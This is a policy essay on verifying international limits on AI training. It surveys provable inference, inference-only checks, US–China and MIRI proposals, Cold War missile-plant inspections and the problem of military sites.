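Cryptography might eventually replace the isolated room. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes proofs that let a company commit to a model and then show that a particular response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI. The proofs would be as convincing from an army as from a company, since they depend on mathematics and not on the owner's honesty. But a proof about one response does not show what the owner's other chips were doing.

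Governments that wanted a halt this winter would have to do without most of these tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on. This seems right, and it means that a halt is possible without the tools but far more expensive.

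### The risk of checking only inference

Many researchers want to start with inference-only verification, which confirms that monitored chips run permitted models and do no training. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui argues against committing all or most technical and political effort to this approach, though she doesn't think it is useless. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue.

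The choice of verification measure affects which agreements are possible. If inspectors can only tell whether a site is training at all, governments must either ban training there or leave it unchecked. A ban would stop even small, harmless training runs, and companies might press their governments to leave the agreement.

Inference-only checks are also weaker when a hidden site exists. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning counts as inference, so a declared data center could produce millions of attempts with an approved model and still pass every check. It could then send the attempts to a small undeclared site, which would use them to train a stronger model. Inspectors could limit how much data leaves the declared site, but ordinary customers need its outputs too. The danger is greater with a state, which could control the declared site through a company and run the hidden one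 itself.

### Proposals for the United States and China

Chinese and Western researchers have at least begun to describe the problem in the same terms. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They group the methods into complementary oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Inspectors and interviews presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitored chips and data centers to the third.

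Oversight is probably the hardest to apply equally, because an auditor at a company can appeal to a regulator or a court, while an auditor at a state laboratory may have nobody to appeal to. Shih and 11 colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want the US and China to develop them in ways both can trust. The group doesn't speak for either government, but its joint list of options gives officials in the new US–China dialogue something concrete to discuss.

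The AI Futures Project goes much further in Plan A, its proposed deal between the two countries. It recommends "total research transparency", under which nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code and experiments, would be public immediately. Model parameters and some training data would stay secret. Some data centers would run only approved models. Others would allow training and experiments but log them for American and Chinese auditors. Anyone could rent compute at this second group of data centers to study the newest models.

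To make models harder to steal, the plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second and copy all of that data to a public database. At that speed, sending out the two-terabyte model described earlier would take 23 days, even if nobody else used the connection.

Openness on this scale would let thousands of outsiders look for violations that a few overworked auditors might miss. It would also help covert projects, because more algorithmic progress would leak. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that 67% would leak, compared with 47% if only redacted reports were published and 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside. It accepts the greater leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Companies would lose many trade secrets under this plan, but armed forces would have to give up secret frontier research altogether.

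MIRI's draft agreement aims to stop progress toward superintelligence, not manage it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
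- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.
- Inspectors at first have continuing physical access to the chips.
- Members restrict research that could advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

At the rate assumed in earlier examples, 16 H100s would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²². Including cooling, they would draw about as much power as 20 American homes, so satellites would not help find them. The coalition would have to trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. It would also need many skilled inspectors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000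 to $3 million.

The draft agreement also supports independent intelligence gathering by the United States and China. Cold War treaties protected this by forbidding either side to interfere with national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and interception. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten such clauses and seven bans on concealment in a database of 33 treaties, all in agreements between two countries. Similar clauses in an AI agreement could forbid a government to jam satellites or disguise a data center's cooling equipment. They would be especially valuable for state sites, because observers could use satellites without requesting access.

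### The inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To check that production had stopped, each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how 30 Americans lived beside the state factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah at a plant owned by Hercules, a private company.

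The Votkinsk plant was still making a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The Americans could measure vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside a limited number of missile canisters each year. They later installed an X-ray machine to check the rest. In 1990 the Soviets moved some missiles out without X-rays during a dispute over how to use the machine, but the two sides settled it within weeks.

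This is good evidence that rivals can accept equal access to a secret state factory and a private one. The inspectors stayed outside the production buildings and watched the exits, so neither Hercules nor the Soviet government had to reveal how it made its missiles. Network taps would similarly let inspectors check what leaves a data center without seeing what is inside.

But a trained model fits on a portable drive, so it is easier to smuggle past a gate than a missile is. The treaty also banned a recognizable object, and inspectors at Votkinsk didn't have to decide what someone intended to do with it. The inspectors couldn't search for secret factories elsewhere, so each government relied mainly on its own intelligence to detect any.

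### Military sites

A government that wanted to continue forbidden training would have the best chance of hiding it at a military site, where it would also have the most convincing excuse for refusing inspectors. An AI cluster on a base might hold war plans or intercepted messages, or help control weapons, so even an honest government might keep inspectors out.

The easiest compromise would be to exempt military sites. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, the 1963 test ban similarly avoided intrusive inspections by leaving out underground explosions. Many underground tests followed, and forbidden AI training could likewise move onto military bases under such an exemption.

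How much an exemption from inspection would weaken a compute limit depends on the size of both. If each country could keep 10,000 H100s free from inspection, it could break MIRI's limit within days. Breaking a limit of 10²⁷ operations would take years, so that limit might hold if other governments could confirm the number of chips. They could try tracking deliveries from the factory, but that would miss smuggled chips and any that a state had made in secret.

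MIRI's survey and Harack and colleagues both recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Two governments could apply this advice by banning large AI data centers from their military bases. Monitors could use satellites to look for violations without entering the bases, and armed forces could still use AI by sending their work to monitored sites elsewhere. The ban would do little about small clusters. It would also require generals to trust monitored sites with secrets they now keep on their own bases, which they would probably refuse to do in wartime.
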